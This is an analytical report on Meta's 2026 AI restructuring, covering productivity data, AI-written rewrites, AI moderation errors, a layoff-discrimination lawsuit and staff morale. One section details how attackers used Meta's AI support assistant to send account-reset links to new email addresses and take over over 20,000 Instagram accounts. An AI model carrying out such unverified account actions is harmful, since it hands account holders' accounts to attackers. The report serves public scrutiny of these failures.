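Researchers have found a similar gap elsewhere. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. With a 180% rise in coding activity, releases per unit of activity fall by 54%, close to the 57% fall in user-facing changes per code change at Meta. The close match is partly luck, because the measures differ and 180% is the top of a range. But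 if a similar gap also appears in software made by others, Meta's layoffs, transfers and token rankings can't be the only cause of the gap at Meta.

The study went a step further than Bosworth by also measuring downloads of the software, which did not rise to match the extra coding. Users may ignore a new feature, so Meta's 36% doesn't show how much value the extra features had.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) gives a more favourable picture of quality. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Even at a constant rate, though, doubling the changes doubles the number of reversals. If the firm reverted 3% of changes, for example, 30 reversals in 1,000 changes would become 60 in 2,000.

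This is broadly consistent with Meta's figures, in which incidents also grew no faster than code. Neither result shows that the extra code was useful, because a pointless change that breaks nothing can stay in place for years. The firm had also told its developers to double their output, which gave them a direct reason to submit more changes.

### Rewrites that took days or months

The strongest evidence for Project OT's basic idea comes from large programs that one engineer and a set of agents rewrote in 2026. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, rewrote about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day.

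GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026) reports that one engineer, with a team's support, did most of the work. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

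No one can carefully read 49,000 lines of code a day. Agents can rewrite a program at that speed because the old version already shows what the new one should do. They can run both versions, compare the results and correct the differences, and people have made most of the decisions about features. Meta's product teams usually have no existing program to copy when they design something new. They also need enough engineers to keep it running and respond when it fails.

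A rewrite may make a program faster, safer or easier to maintain, but it would look like a failure by Bosworth's measures because it produces an enormous amount of code and almost no new features. Meta's gap could include valuable work of this kind. The rewrites also show that a very small team can replace a much larger one on a well-defined project, but the 60% scenarios relied on a broader claim.

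### Agents since June

Agents have improved a lot since Bosworth's post. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Fable 5.2 also scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition that measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's code.

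If maintainers would accept about half of an agent's changes, as in that last result, someone still has to review all of them to find that half. Even if maintainers would accept 95%, engineers would have to read every change unless tests could identify the other 5%. Orosz reported in September that Anthropic and the software company Linear were trying out agents that fix bugs and tidy up code automatically. The agents worked better than people would recently have expected, but engineers still had to review their code before merging it.

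The Next Web argues that the question is whether Meta's feature output ever catches up with its code. To match June's level of code, user-facing changes would have to grow by another 135%. Cutting teams by 60% would require a smaller increase. Each remaining employee would have to do 2.5 times as much work, so if the 36% gain applied to every employee, Meta would need a further 84% increase in work per person. Zuckerberg expected agents to bring benefits by early January 2027, but Meta has not released a newer version of Bosworth's comparison.

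## Automated decisions that failed users: Instagram accounts and content moderation

The internal posts that recorded a 40% rise in major incidents gave few details about them. Outsiders know more about two failures that affected Meta's users. Attackers took over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts through an AI support assistant, and employees complained that content moderation had got worse as AI replaced human reviewers. Critics have blamed both failures on Meta's rush to replace people, though the evidence for this is stronger for moderation.

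### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta released an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram. It could answer questions and carry out some requests, such as resetting a password, and it typically responded in under five seconds, according to Meta (2026). Meta also began offering it to people who couldn't log in, starting with selected cases in the United States and Canada. These requests are difficult for any support desk because the person asking can't prove who they are by logging in.

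Companies often solve this by sending a link to the email address already on file for the account. Whoever opens the link controls that address and is therefore probably the owner. But if the company sends the link to a new address that the person has just supplied, opening it doesn't show that they own the account. Meta's system did not compare the two addresses. It should have rejected requests that gave an unfamiliar address, but it sent the link anyway, as Meta admitted in a notice quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

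The flaw did not affect accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. The hackers said their method failed against these accounts, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force and the cosmetics chain Sephora, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. The attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the White House and Space Force accounts. They also said they had taken short usernames with a resale value of more than $500,000, so politics was not their only motive.

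Meta's filing in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by a breach that began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May. That is an average of 460 accounts a day for 44 days. Instagram has around two billion users, so the attackers reached roughly one in 100,000.

Word of the method began to spread on the messaging service Telegram on 31 May, the same day Meta discovered the breach. This suggests that publicity, rather than Meta's own monitoring, alerted the company. In March, Meta had said that one of its new AI systems stopped an account takeover by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. The defaced accounts would have shown at least the changed password and the profile edits. Meta has not explained whether the system was checking those accounts.

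Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said by 1 June that the company had resolved the problem. Two days later, *Hackers continue to exploit Meta's AI agents* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited reports that takeovers were still possible. Meta then disabled the chatbot, cancelled the links it had sent to attackers and made the affected users reset their passwords. The company also removed the code that let the chatbot reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots for similar flaws. The Decoder gives the tool's name as "High Touch Support" and says the campaign lasted nearly seven weeks, which would include the days after the first fix.

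Some victims complained that when they sought help, Meta often sent them to automated assistance and gave them little access to its staff, according to CyberInsider. The attackers could have read victims' direct messages and seen their dates of birth and contact details. Meta said it didn't know what information, if any, the attackers had looked at. It did not offer the victims identity-theft protection.

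### What caused the missing check

In its notice, Meta blamed a bug in a "separate code path" and said the support tool had "functioned as intended". By this account, nobody talked the AI model into breaking a rule. But Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, speaking to Krebs on Security, compared chatbots to human support staff whom a caller can trick into granting access.

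The two explanations call for different repairs. If attackers can persuade a model, the company has to limit what the model can do. If the surrounding software lacks a check, a programmer can add it, and an ordinary web form connected to the same software would have been just as unsafe. Meta's explanation fits the details it has published, but it understates the AI assistant's role. Meta had chosen to let the assistant start password resets without staff approval, and an employee might have questioned a new email address for the Obama White House account.

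Meta did not say who wrote or reviewed the faulty code. The best-known explanation comes from Gergely Orosz, who talked to people inside the company. He wrote in June that AI had written and reviewed the code while Meta was gutting its security teams. He reported that Instagram's Trust and Safety team had lost around half its staff to layoffs and AI training work, and that changes with no human review had become very common. As evidence that the faulty change was one of them, he wrote that it "looked like one of these". He doesn't cite the change's history, and no first-hand source has confirmed his explanation.

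Orosz also suspects a connection with the departure of Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, announced on 2 June. Orosz suggests that Rosen might have warned against cutting the security teams and been ignored, but offers only the timing as evidence. By late August, Tina was presenting the insiders' explanation as the direct cause of the breach and blaming it on the first layoffs.

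The dates make the second of those claims hard to sustain.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Meta previews the support assistant |
| January 2026 | Executives devise Project OT |
| 19 March | Meta releases the assistant widely |
| 17 April | The breach begins, according to Meta's filing |
| Late April | Meta starts moving engineers from product teams to AI training, by Orosz's dating |
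| 20 May | Meta lays off about 10% of its staff |
| 31 May | Meta discovers the breach |

The check was already missing 33 days before the layoffs, and probably before most of the transfers. Telegram messages reviewed by 404 Media suggest the flaw had existed for several months (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*).

The loss of staff could still have delayed the discovery, since a team with half its people is more likely to miss a few hundred suspicious resets a day. The layoffs could explain only the last 11 of the 44 days. The transfers are a more likely cause because they began earlier, and Orosz says they hit infrastructure and security teams especially hard. He also heard that Meta had cancelled some planned layoffs in British infrastructure and security teams after a consultation period. Managers may have decided they couldn't spare those engineers, but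 Orosz doesn't give Meta's reason.

Even so, AI may have written the faulty code. Meta was urging its engineers to use agents well before 17 April, but people have always been able to write this kind of bug too. The record of who submitted and approved the change would probably settle the question, but Meta has not published it.

### The complaints about moderation

Content moderation means deciding which posts and accounts break a platform's rules and what to do about them. When it announced the support assistant in March, Meta also said it would bring more advanced AI systems into this work "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to use the new systems only once they consistently did better than its existing methods. People would still make the most complex decisions and play "a key role" in appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

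The change went faster than that timetable suggests. By June, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026). The headline of *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) applied the 90% to staff instead of reviews. The two shares can differ. If nine in ten reviews take one minute each and the tenth takes nine minutes, automating the quick ones removes 90% of the reviews but only half of the work.

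Users complained before employees did. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people would play "a key role" in appeals, although that need not mean that a person reads every case.

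On 25 November the Guardian's Aisha Down published the accounts of several unnamed Meta employees. One described "skeleton teams" that had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, mistakenly writes that the teams still had half or two-thirds of their staff.

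According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), the same employee had several times recently gone to raise a problem with a team and found the whole team gone. Employees said the AI systems often removed posts that broke no rule and struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English. Mistakes had also become harder to correct. One employee said that even someone who knew a person at Meta would find it very difficult to reach anyone who could help with a complicated case.

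Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans, on average, and found 10% more violations. It also said users could appeal, and called any claim of politically motivated enforcement baseless. Wallace had reported both figures three weeks earlier, so Meta did not run these tests in response to the Guardian's findings.

The employees could see which colleagues had gone and which cases had reached them, but a moderator who deals mainly with mistakes can't tell how common mistakes are among billions of posts. Meta can measure the rate, but it has not published the test, the results for each language or its definition of a mistake. It also has not said whether the humans in the comparison were its own specialists or contractors working through a long queue.

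### Errors during elections

Wallace describes several mistakes from the autumn that had public consequences. On 17 October Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes during a day of action to encourage early voting. Stone first blamed unusually high rates of posting and sharing. The next day he said security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, and had wrongly taken down the account.

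In Brazil, the campaign of President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva complained to the electoral court that Meta was restricting his posts and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" that Meta's automatic translation had rendered as "future president". The Portuguese words for prisoner and president, *presidiário* and *presidente*, look similar.

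The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta denied favouring anyone and blamed technical errors. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The electoral prosecutor's office was not convinced by Meta's explanation, arguing that the errors had varied by candidate. Lula won the election on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

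These cases are weaker evidence about AI moderation than they seem. A security system that looks for unusual traffic suspended No Kings, and a translation tool garbled the comments about Bolsonaro. It is unclear whether either was among the systems that Meta compared with human reviewers, so its 13% figure could be accurate and still not apply to either mistake. The cases do show how Meta handles high-stakes errors. It told the Brazilian court that a person would review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, a guarantee that the users in Constantin's report did not have.

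### How a better average can hide worse results

Meta's figures and the employees' complaints could both be true. Suppose human reviewers make mistakes in 10% of their decisions in every language, while an AI system makes fewer mistakes in the languages with the most training data and more in a language with little.

| Language group | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
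| Large languages | 9,000 | 900 | 720 | −20% |
| A small language | 1,000 | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 870 | −13% |

The total matches Meta's figure, yet speakers of the small language face 50% more mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the languages with the most posts will dominate any average that counts all decisions equally. Meta also says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before, but a system can cover a language and still make frequent mistakes in it.

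An average can hide equally uneven results across types of violation. In March, Meta reported that in early tests an AI system had cut the rate of mistakes on sexual solicitation by more than 60%. If such posts accounted for a fifth of all the reviewers' mistakes, that improvement alone would supply 12 of the 13 percentage points, and other types of violation would have barely improved. This is only an illustration, because the two results come from different tests, but when one category improves by far more than the average, others must improve by less.

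AI mistakes also tend to repeat. Suppose one human reviewer in ten doesn't know a certain slang word and takes it for a threat. Reviewers will remove about 10% of the harmless posts with that word, and if a randomly chosen colleague reviews each appeal, only about 1% will stay removed. A single AI model that misclassifies the word as a threat may remove all of them. If the same model handles the appeals, it will probably reject them for the same reason.

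This makes appeals as important as the original decisions. Suppose human reviewers wrongly remove 100 posts and appeals restore 60, leaving 40 wrongly removed. With 13% fewer errors, AI would wrongly remove 87. If appeals restored only 40% of those, 52 would stay down, 30% more than before. Appeals would have to correct at least 54% of the AI's errors to leave users no worse off than under human reviewers. Meta has not published the rate at which appeals correct errors made by its new systems.

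One employee told the Guardian that automated systems can make mistakes at a greater scale because they work faster. If Meta's 13% refers to the rate of mistakes, a system that makes 15% more decisions than human reviewers will make about as many mistakes as they did. Users may still benefit overall, because the same system catches more scams and illegal content. That depends on how many harmless posts it removes for each extra violation it finds, and Meta's two percentages don't give that ratio.

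### How far the failures trace to Project OT

Project OT did not produce the support assistant. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) was already promoting AI-assisted account recovery in December, a month before the retreat in Hawaii. It credited AI with helping to make recovery faster and simpler, and said new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year. The assistant may not have replaced many people either. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security described Instagram's human support as notoriously poor and said recovering a valuable account could take weeks.

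The takeovers and Project OT share the assumption that an AI system can act on its own before its owner has shown that the safeguards around it work. Orosz draws a more direct link. After Reuters revealed the plan, he again described the takeovers as an outcome of the May layoffs and transfers. Meta's dates show that the layoffs did not create the flaw, but they don't show whether the loss of engineers helped it last.

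The evidence for a link to Project OT is stronger for moderation, at least for its staffing. Employees told the Guardian that layoffs across the company had severely affected content reviewers. The May layoffs were the first wave of Project OT, so if those employees are right, the project helped to create the skeleton teams. Some of the teams' losses may have come from transfers or cuts outside the project. The reported losses of half to two-thirds are close to the 60% in Project OT's most drastic scenarios, but this may be a coincidence, since Meta has not said whether those scenarios included moderation teams.

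Meta also had older, separate reasons to automate moderation. It was experimenting with more advanced systems in 2025, and it has long used contractors to review disturbing material, including workers in Kenya whose treatment drew heavy criticism. Heer, who has little sympathy for Meta, accepts that both human and AI moderation have serious problems. Sparing people from watching violent videos all day is a good reason to automate some of this work, even if it saves no money.

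Contractors are employed by other companies, so replacing them would not show up in Meta's headcount or in the 10% cut. Zuckerberg's decision on 19 May stopped planning for another round of layoffs at Meta, but the company continued to automate moderation. The 90% goal, which the Financial Times reported after that decision, has a deadline of the end of December 2026.

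## The lawsuit over how people were chosen for layoff

Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company on 13 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. They allege that Meta used AI systems to help choose whom to lay off in May, and that the systems disadvantaged people who had been on medical, parental or family leave. According to Carrier Management (2026), this appears to be the first case against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs. Meta denies the allegations, and the court has not yet ruled on whether they are true.

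### What the employees allege

All 26 plaintiffs had taken legally protected leave and had requested or received an adjustment at work for a disability, according to *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026). Eight women took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men took parental leave, and one woman took leave to care for a relative. Another plaintiff says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him picked for the layoffs.

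Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the systems that the plaintiffs say Meta used to score, rank and select people:

- Metamate, an AI assistant for Meta's staff
- "second brain" agents, trained on employees' own messages and documents
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email
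- dashboards showing how many AI tokens each employee used
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews

Accounts of the complaint differ on how much the AI allegedly decided. According to FindLaw, the plaintiffs claim that AI systems generated the layoff lists, rather than managers' judgement. Black (2026), in *'Wave of the Future'*, describes a weaker allegation, that AI-powered and algorithmic data affected who was eligible for dismissal. The weaker allegation is easier to prove and would be enough for most of the legal claims.

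The 21 claims rest on federal laws covering family and medical leave, disability, sex discrimination and pregnancy, and on state laws in California, Washington, New York and elsewhere. The plaintiffs asked the court to stop Meta from completing their dismissals while they pursued their cases. They also want remedies that could include reinstatement, back pay, lost shares and damages, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

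The dates weaken the keystroke allegation. Meta announced its recording programme on 21 April, so the programme could have supplied at most 29 days of data before the layoffs. Meta had also promised not to use that data to assess performance. But the plaintiffs also describe email, messages and browser history, which an employer can collect in other ways, so their case doesn't depend on that programme alone.

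### How an activity total can penalise leave

Suppose a system records 100 units of activity a month for each of two equally productive people while they are working. If one works all year and the other takes four months' leave, their yearly totals are 1,200 and 800. Without an adjustment for leave, the second person's total is 33% lower. For the 12 weeks of leave a year that federal law protects, the gap would be 23%.

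A gap of that size can determine who is dismissed in a ranking. Suppose yearly totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20% of the average, and the company dismisses the lowest tenth. The cut-off is then about 74% of the average. An average employee who was away for four months would score 67% of the average and lose their job. To keep it, they would have to be 12% more productive than average in the months they worked. About 72% of the people who took four months off would fall below the cut-off, compared with 10% of everyone else.

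No account suggests that Meta ranked people by activity alone. If activity made up a fifth of a combined score, four months' leave would lower that score by less than 7%. This would matter mainly to people already near the cut-off.

The simplest remedy is to divide each total by the months worked, which gives both people 100 a month. This would help most of those on parental leave, but not someone whose disability slows their work or someone who needs a few weeks to pick up their projects after a long absence.

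The mechanism also depends on when someone took leave. FindLaw reports that Meta selected the plaintiffs within 24 months of their taking or requesting leave or an adjustment. Someone who returned to work in autumn 2024 would have had a normal activity total for all of 2025, so their selection would need a different explanation, such as a poor 2024 rating that Meta still took into account.

### Meta's answer

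A Meta spokesperson said that workforce decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". In court, the company relied on a sworn declaration by Linh Doan, a human-resources director, who stated that business leaders had chosen whom to lay off by job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of the reporting structure. According to Doan, AI made none of the selection decisions, and Meta chose no plaintiff because of leave or disability.

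Meta has said that people made the final choice. It also denied using employees' AI usage as a basis for layoffs or performance reviews, Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*. The plaintiffs say that AI usage did factor into the reviews. Meta had some of the data they describe from its token rankings, but that doesn't show that anyone consulted the data when choosing whom to dismiss.

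Of the items on Doan's list, past performance ratings matter most for this dispute because leave can affect them, unlike location or job function. Leave could therefore count against an employee even if a person made the decision. If a manager gave someone a lower rating because they seemed to have done little that year, another manager could later apply that rating in good faith and pass on the penalty without ever seeing an activity score. A manager who asked an AI assistant to summarise an employee's year would also get a shorter list of achievements for someone who had been away for a third of it.

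The Checkpoint review system, which Fortune described as rewarding output over effort, increases this risk. It is unclear whether Checkpoint had produced any ratings by May or how it treats months of leave.

### The "Irreplaceable Talent" tool

Reuters found that a human-resources tool sorted staff into categories such as "Irreplaceable Talent" and that unspecified "AI systems" were to support unit heads. Both findings bear on the case, but Reuters published them two days after the most recent hearing, so the plaintiffs could not have used them there.

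The tool is evidence that Meta was sorting its employees during the restructuring. But the published accounts don't say whether it used AI, what data it drew on or whether it played any part in the May layoffs. Its best-known category suggests that Meta wanted to identify people to keep, perhaps to pay them more. Such a list could still raise everyone else's risk of being laid off. If a team of 20 has to lose two people and five are protected, the risk for each of the other 15 rises from 10% to 13%. An employee who had been on leave might miss that protection even if no system had marked them for dismissal.

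Meta has said that people decide performance ratings and promotions, but the systems for unit heads could still gather the evidence or suggest a rating. A unit head with 50 employees would probably depend on such software more than the manager of a team of eight.

Neither finding confirms the plaintiffs' account. But Project OT also included pushing out poor performers, so an employee whose rating was unfairly lowered because of leave could have been at risk of either being laid off or being pushed out for poor performance.

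### What each side would have to show

The plaintiffs don't have to prove that AI chose anyone, because counting protected leave against people breaks the same laws even if the employer does it in a spreadsheet. Using AI without penalising leave may not break any of those laws. The manager's alleged warning, which doesn't involve AI, would be strong evidence for that one plaintiff.

Under the federal leave law, an employer may not treat protected leave as a negative factor in decisions about someone's job. It can still dismiss a person on leave who would have lost the job anyway, for example because the whole team closed.

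The plaintiffs also argue "disparate impact", meaning that a rule that looked neutral harmed a protected group more than others. An employer can generally defend such a rule by showing that the business needs it, but employees can still win if a less harmful rule would have worked. If Meta did use unadjusted totals, this defence would be weak, because dividing them by months worked takes almost no effort. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't*, a law firm's note to employers, says the suit's claims are unproven but should prompt companies to ask what their neutral measures actually measure.

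The phrase "made by people" may also matter less in California than elsewhere, because since October 2025 the state's civil rights regulations have covered software that helps a person make an employment decision, as well as software that makes the decision itself.

| Question | Evidence that would help the plaintiffs | Evidence that would help Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Did activity or AI-use data reach the people who chose? | Scores attached to draft layoff lists, or logs of managers opening the dashboards | Written reasons from the time that match Doan's criteria, and logs showing that nobody involved opened the data |
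| Did the ratings allow for leave? | Ratings that fell in years with leave and recovered afterwards | A rule for adjusting ratings, and proof that managers followed it |
| Did people who took leave lose their jobs more often? | A higher rate than among colleagues with the same job, level and location | Similar rates once the comparison takes those factors into account |
| Would these 26 have gone anyway? | Colleagues with similar records and no leave who kept their jobs | Closed teams or roles, or poor ratings from before the leave |

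Answering the third question requires figures that only Meta has. Twenty-six people who took leave lost their jobs, but that alone is not evidence of bias. If 4,000 employees had taken leave in the relevant period, a fair 10% cut would have removed about 400 of them, and chance would normally change that number by fewer than 40 in either direction. If Meta had dismissed 600 of them, chance could not explain the difference, though a concentration of leave-takers in the hardest-hit departments might.

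### The rulings in July and August

On 17 July District Judge William Orrick refused to issue a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order that would have stopped Meta from completing the dismissals, which were due to take effect from 22 July. Orrick wrote that the plaintiffs lacked evidence about how Meta had used AI because they "were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports that Orrick felt bound to take Meta at its word because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it with. He did not find that Meta's account was true, and wrote that the plaintiffs would need access to evidence during arbitration to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

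Orrick also found that there were "serious questions" about the merits, a lower standard than being likely to win. He decided that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win. Their lawyers said the finding confirmed that the core of the case was moving forward, which made it sound like more of a victory than it was.

To get an emergency order, the plaintiffs also had to show harm that could not be repaired later. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists the five harms they claimed: losing health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares, work visas, and any chance to undo the layoffs once they were final. Their lawyer Barbara Cowan told the judge there was "no do-over for bonding with a new baby". Erin Connell, representing Meta, replied that the plaintiffs' loss was subsidised insurance, according to CXM's *Judge Won't Block Meta AI Layoffs, But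 Leaves Door Open*. Judge Orrick held that money could make up for four of the five harms.

The exception was the harm to four plaintiffs' immigration status, which Orrick thought was probably irreparable. Meta sponsored their visas, which gave them up to 60 days after their jobs ended to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. For someone whose job ended on 22 July, that period would run out on 20 September, and back pay can't restore a right to live in the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how it had selected the four.

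Orrick still had to decide whether to grant a preliminary injunction, which would have put the plaintiffs back in their jobs until their arbitration cases ended. Meta argued that it would set a "dangerous and unworkable precedent", according to MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026). At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction, because the evidence so far did not persuade him that they would probably win. Miller (2026) reports in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* that Orrick thought their claims were better suited to arbitration. No later ruling seems to be public.

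### Why the answer may stay private

Like most American workers, the plaintiffs had signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, in which a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. The agreements let them ask a court only for temporary relief, so they have begun separate arbitration cases for their main claims.

This makes it harder to prove a pattern. Christine Webber, a lawyer who represents workers but is not involved in the case, told Reuters that even an employee who proved that a system discriminated would have no way to tell colleagues. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer whom Black interviewed, expects the decisions to be confidential and to set little precedent. He also thinks arbitrators tend to favour companies that appear before them repeatedly. Job applicants who are suing the software company Workday over its screening tools don't face this obstacle, because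 they never signed an arbitration agreement with the company.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have publicly asked current and former Meta employees who know how the company used AI in the selection to contact them. The plaintiffs can also ask in arbitration for an independent audit of the layoffs. An auditor with Meta's records could adjust each rating and score for leave, apply the selection criteria again and count how many names on the list changed. Meta's account would be much stronger if hardly any did, but if the people who had taken leave dropped off the list, it would matter very little whether a manager or a program had drawn it up.

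## Morale, resignations and the claim of a mercenary culture

The 26 people suing Meta had lost their jobs, but many employees who kept theirs were angry too. In Meta's half-yearly Pulse survey, favourable sentiment fell from 74% to 55%. Gergely Orosz expects the harm to last. He argues that Meta has created a "mercenary" culture, in which people stay mainly for the money and the best employees leave.

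### What the Pulse survey measures

Published accounts of the 2026 survey give the two scores but not the questions, though reports on earlier staff surveys show what Meta has tended to ask. In late 2021, half the employees in the Pulse survey said that Facebook made the world better, according to Varnham O'Regan and Toonkel's *Does Facebook Make the World Better?*. AlphaStreet's *Survey reveals low employee morale at Facebook* describes a 2018 survey of about 29,000 employees that also covered pride and optimism. In 2023 Meta asked whether employees trusted its leaders and felt valued, according to Digital Planet, a research programme at Tufts University.

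| Survey | What it measured | Favourable | Previous result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Overall score | 70% | 73% |
| 2018 | Optimism about the company's future | 52% | 84% |
| 2018 | Pride in working at Facebook | 70% | 87% |
| By May 2023 | Confidence in leadership | 26% | 31% |
| By May 2023 | Feeling valued | 43% | 58% |
| 2026 | Overall score | 55% | 74% |

The overall score probably combines many questions, so 55% doesn't mean that 55% of employees were happy. It also can't show how strongly people felt, because in most surveys of this kind, an employee who moves from "agree" to "neutral" lowers the score as much as one who moves from "agree" to "strongly disagree".

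No account gives the survey's dates. Meta surveyed its staff in October 2022 and again before the end of May 2023. If it has kept to that timetable, the 74% score dates from autumn 2025, before executives devised Project OT, and the 55% score from spring 2026. Employees might then have answered before 20 May, in which case the lower score would reflect their fear of the layoffs and anger about the tracking software, but not the layoffs themselves. Meta would also have run another survey in October 2026, but no later result seems to be public.

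If the survey came after the layoffs, the transfers alone could not explain the fall. The 7,000 people Meta moved made up about a tenth of the remaining staff. Even if 74% of them had been favourable, like the staff as a whole, and all of those had turned unfavourable, the overall score would have dropped by only about eight points. Most of the 19-point fall would have come from people who had kept their jobs and their teams.

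At an internal session called "Tuesdays with Boz" on 2 June, Bosworth said morale was maybe not the worst in his 20 years at the company, but "it's definitely up there". According to IBTimes UK's *'The Vibes Are Off'*, he compared the mood to the aftermath of Cambridge Analytica, the 2018 scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. The overall score in the 2018 survey, which followed that scandal, was 15 points higher than in 2026, so he was understating the problem if the two scores are comparable.

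### Protest inside the company

Much of the protest took place on Meta's internal network, where employees posted the elephant pictures under executives' messages and complained about the tracking software. Some confronted Bosworth directly, Politis reports. Opponents of the tracking compared Meta to a "data extraction factory". The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that one employee adapted a workplace-safety joke from the sitcom *The Office* to read "0 days since our last nonsense".

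In the second week of June, an employee interrupted a livestreamed presentation to thousands of colleagues, used an open microphone to attack the company and demanded that the hosts pass on a personal message. WIRED described the incident, as did Raw Story's *'Gulag': Revolt ignites against Mark Zuckerberg inside Meta's massive AI unit* (2026). Zuckerberg sent his memo admitting mistakes that Friday, though no source reports that he was responding to the interruption.

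Labour organising also "gained traction", according to TechSpot, or "gathered pace", according to The Next Web, but neither names a union, counts the people involved or describes any demands. The closest available measure is the petition against tracking, which more than 1,600 employees signed, according to The Straits Times, or more than 1,800 by the highest count. Either figure is about 2% of Meta's employees, and signing a petition takes much less commitment than joining a union.

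Other employees wanted to leave. Several of the more than a dozen current and former staff WIRED interviewed said they were quietly hoping Meta would lay them off so that they would get the severance package. Someone who resigned in early May would have lost that package, so Meta's notice of the layoffs may have delayed some resignations until after 20 May, when the remaining staff knew they weren't getting it.

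More than half of the sentiment recorded in the Pulse score was still favourable, which doesn't support one Instagram employee's claim to WIRED that "everyone is unhappy" except the executives. But Meta depends on particular engineers, so a minority who organise, complain or take other jobs can still damage the company.

### Orosz's argument

Orosz developed his argument in two issues of his newsletter, one before Reuters revealed Project OT and one after. It goes roughly as follows:

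1. Between March and June, Meta treated engineers as interchangeable. It moved them to AI training work without asking them or their managers, even when a team depended on them.
2. Engineers concluded that Meta would lay them off whenever AI could do their work. They can't control how fast AI improves, so good work no longer protects them, and they have job security "only until the next model release".
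3. The sensible response is to earn as much as possible in the time that is left. The company's mission stops being a reason to stay.
4. Engineers with good offers from elsewhere leave first.
5. Those who remain want the money, need Meta to sponsor their visas or have no better option. Meta then loses to companies whose employees believe in what they are building.

A modest number of resignations could do a lot of damage this way. Suppose 20 engineers in a group of 100 could easily get an equally good job elsewhere. If half of them and four of the other 80 leave, the group loses 14% of its people but half of its most employable ones. Project OT increased this risk, because a "talent-dense" pod of four can't easily replace its best member.

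The argument also helps explain why Meta's promises had a limited effect. Zuckerberg said only that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026. He also expected agents to become much more useful, so an engineer who believed him could still look for another job before 2027.

### Retention awards and resignations

The best evidence for the argument is what Meta offered to people who resigned. Long-serving engineers told Orosz that the company had not made counteroffers before. By August it was offering extra shares worth between $400,000 and more than $1 million, usually released over three years. Orosz spoke to seven people with such offers, all staff or principal engineers, the levels above senior. They knew of nobody at lower levels who had received one.

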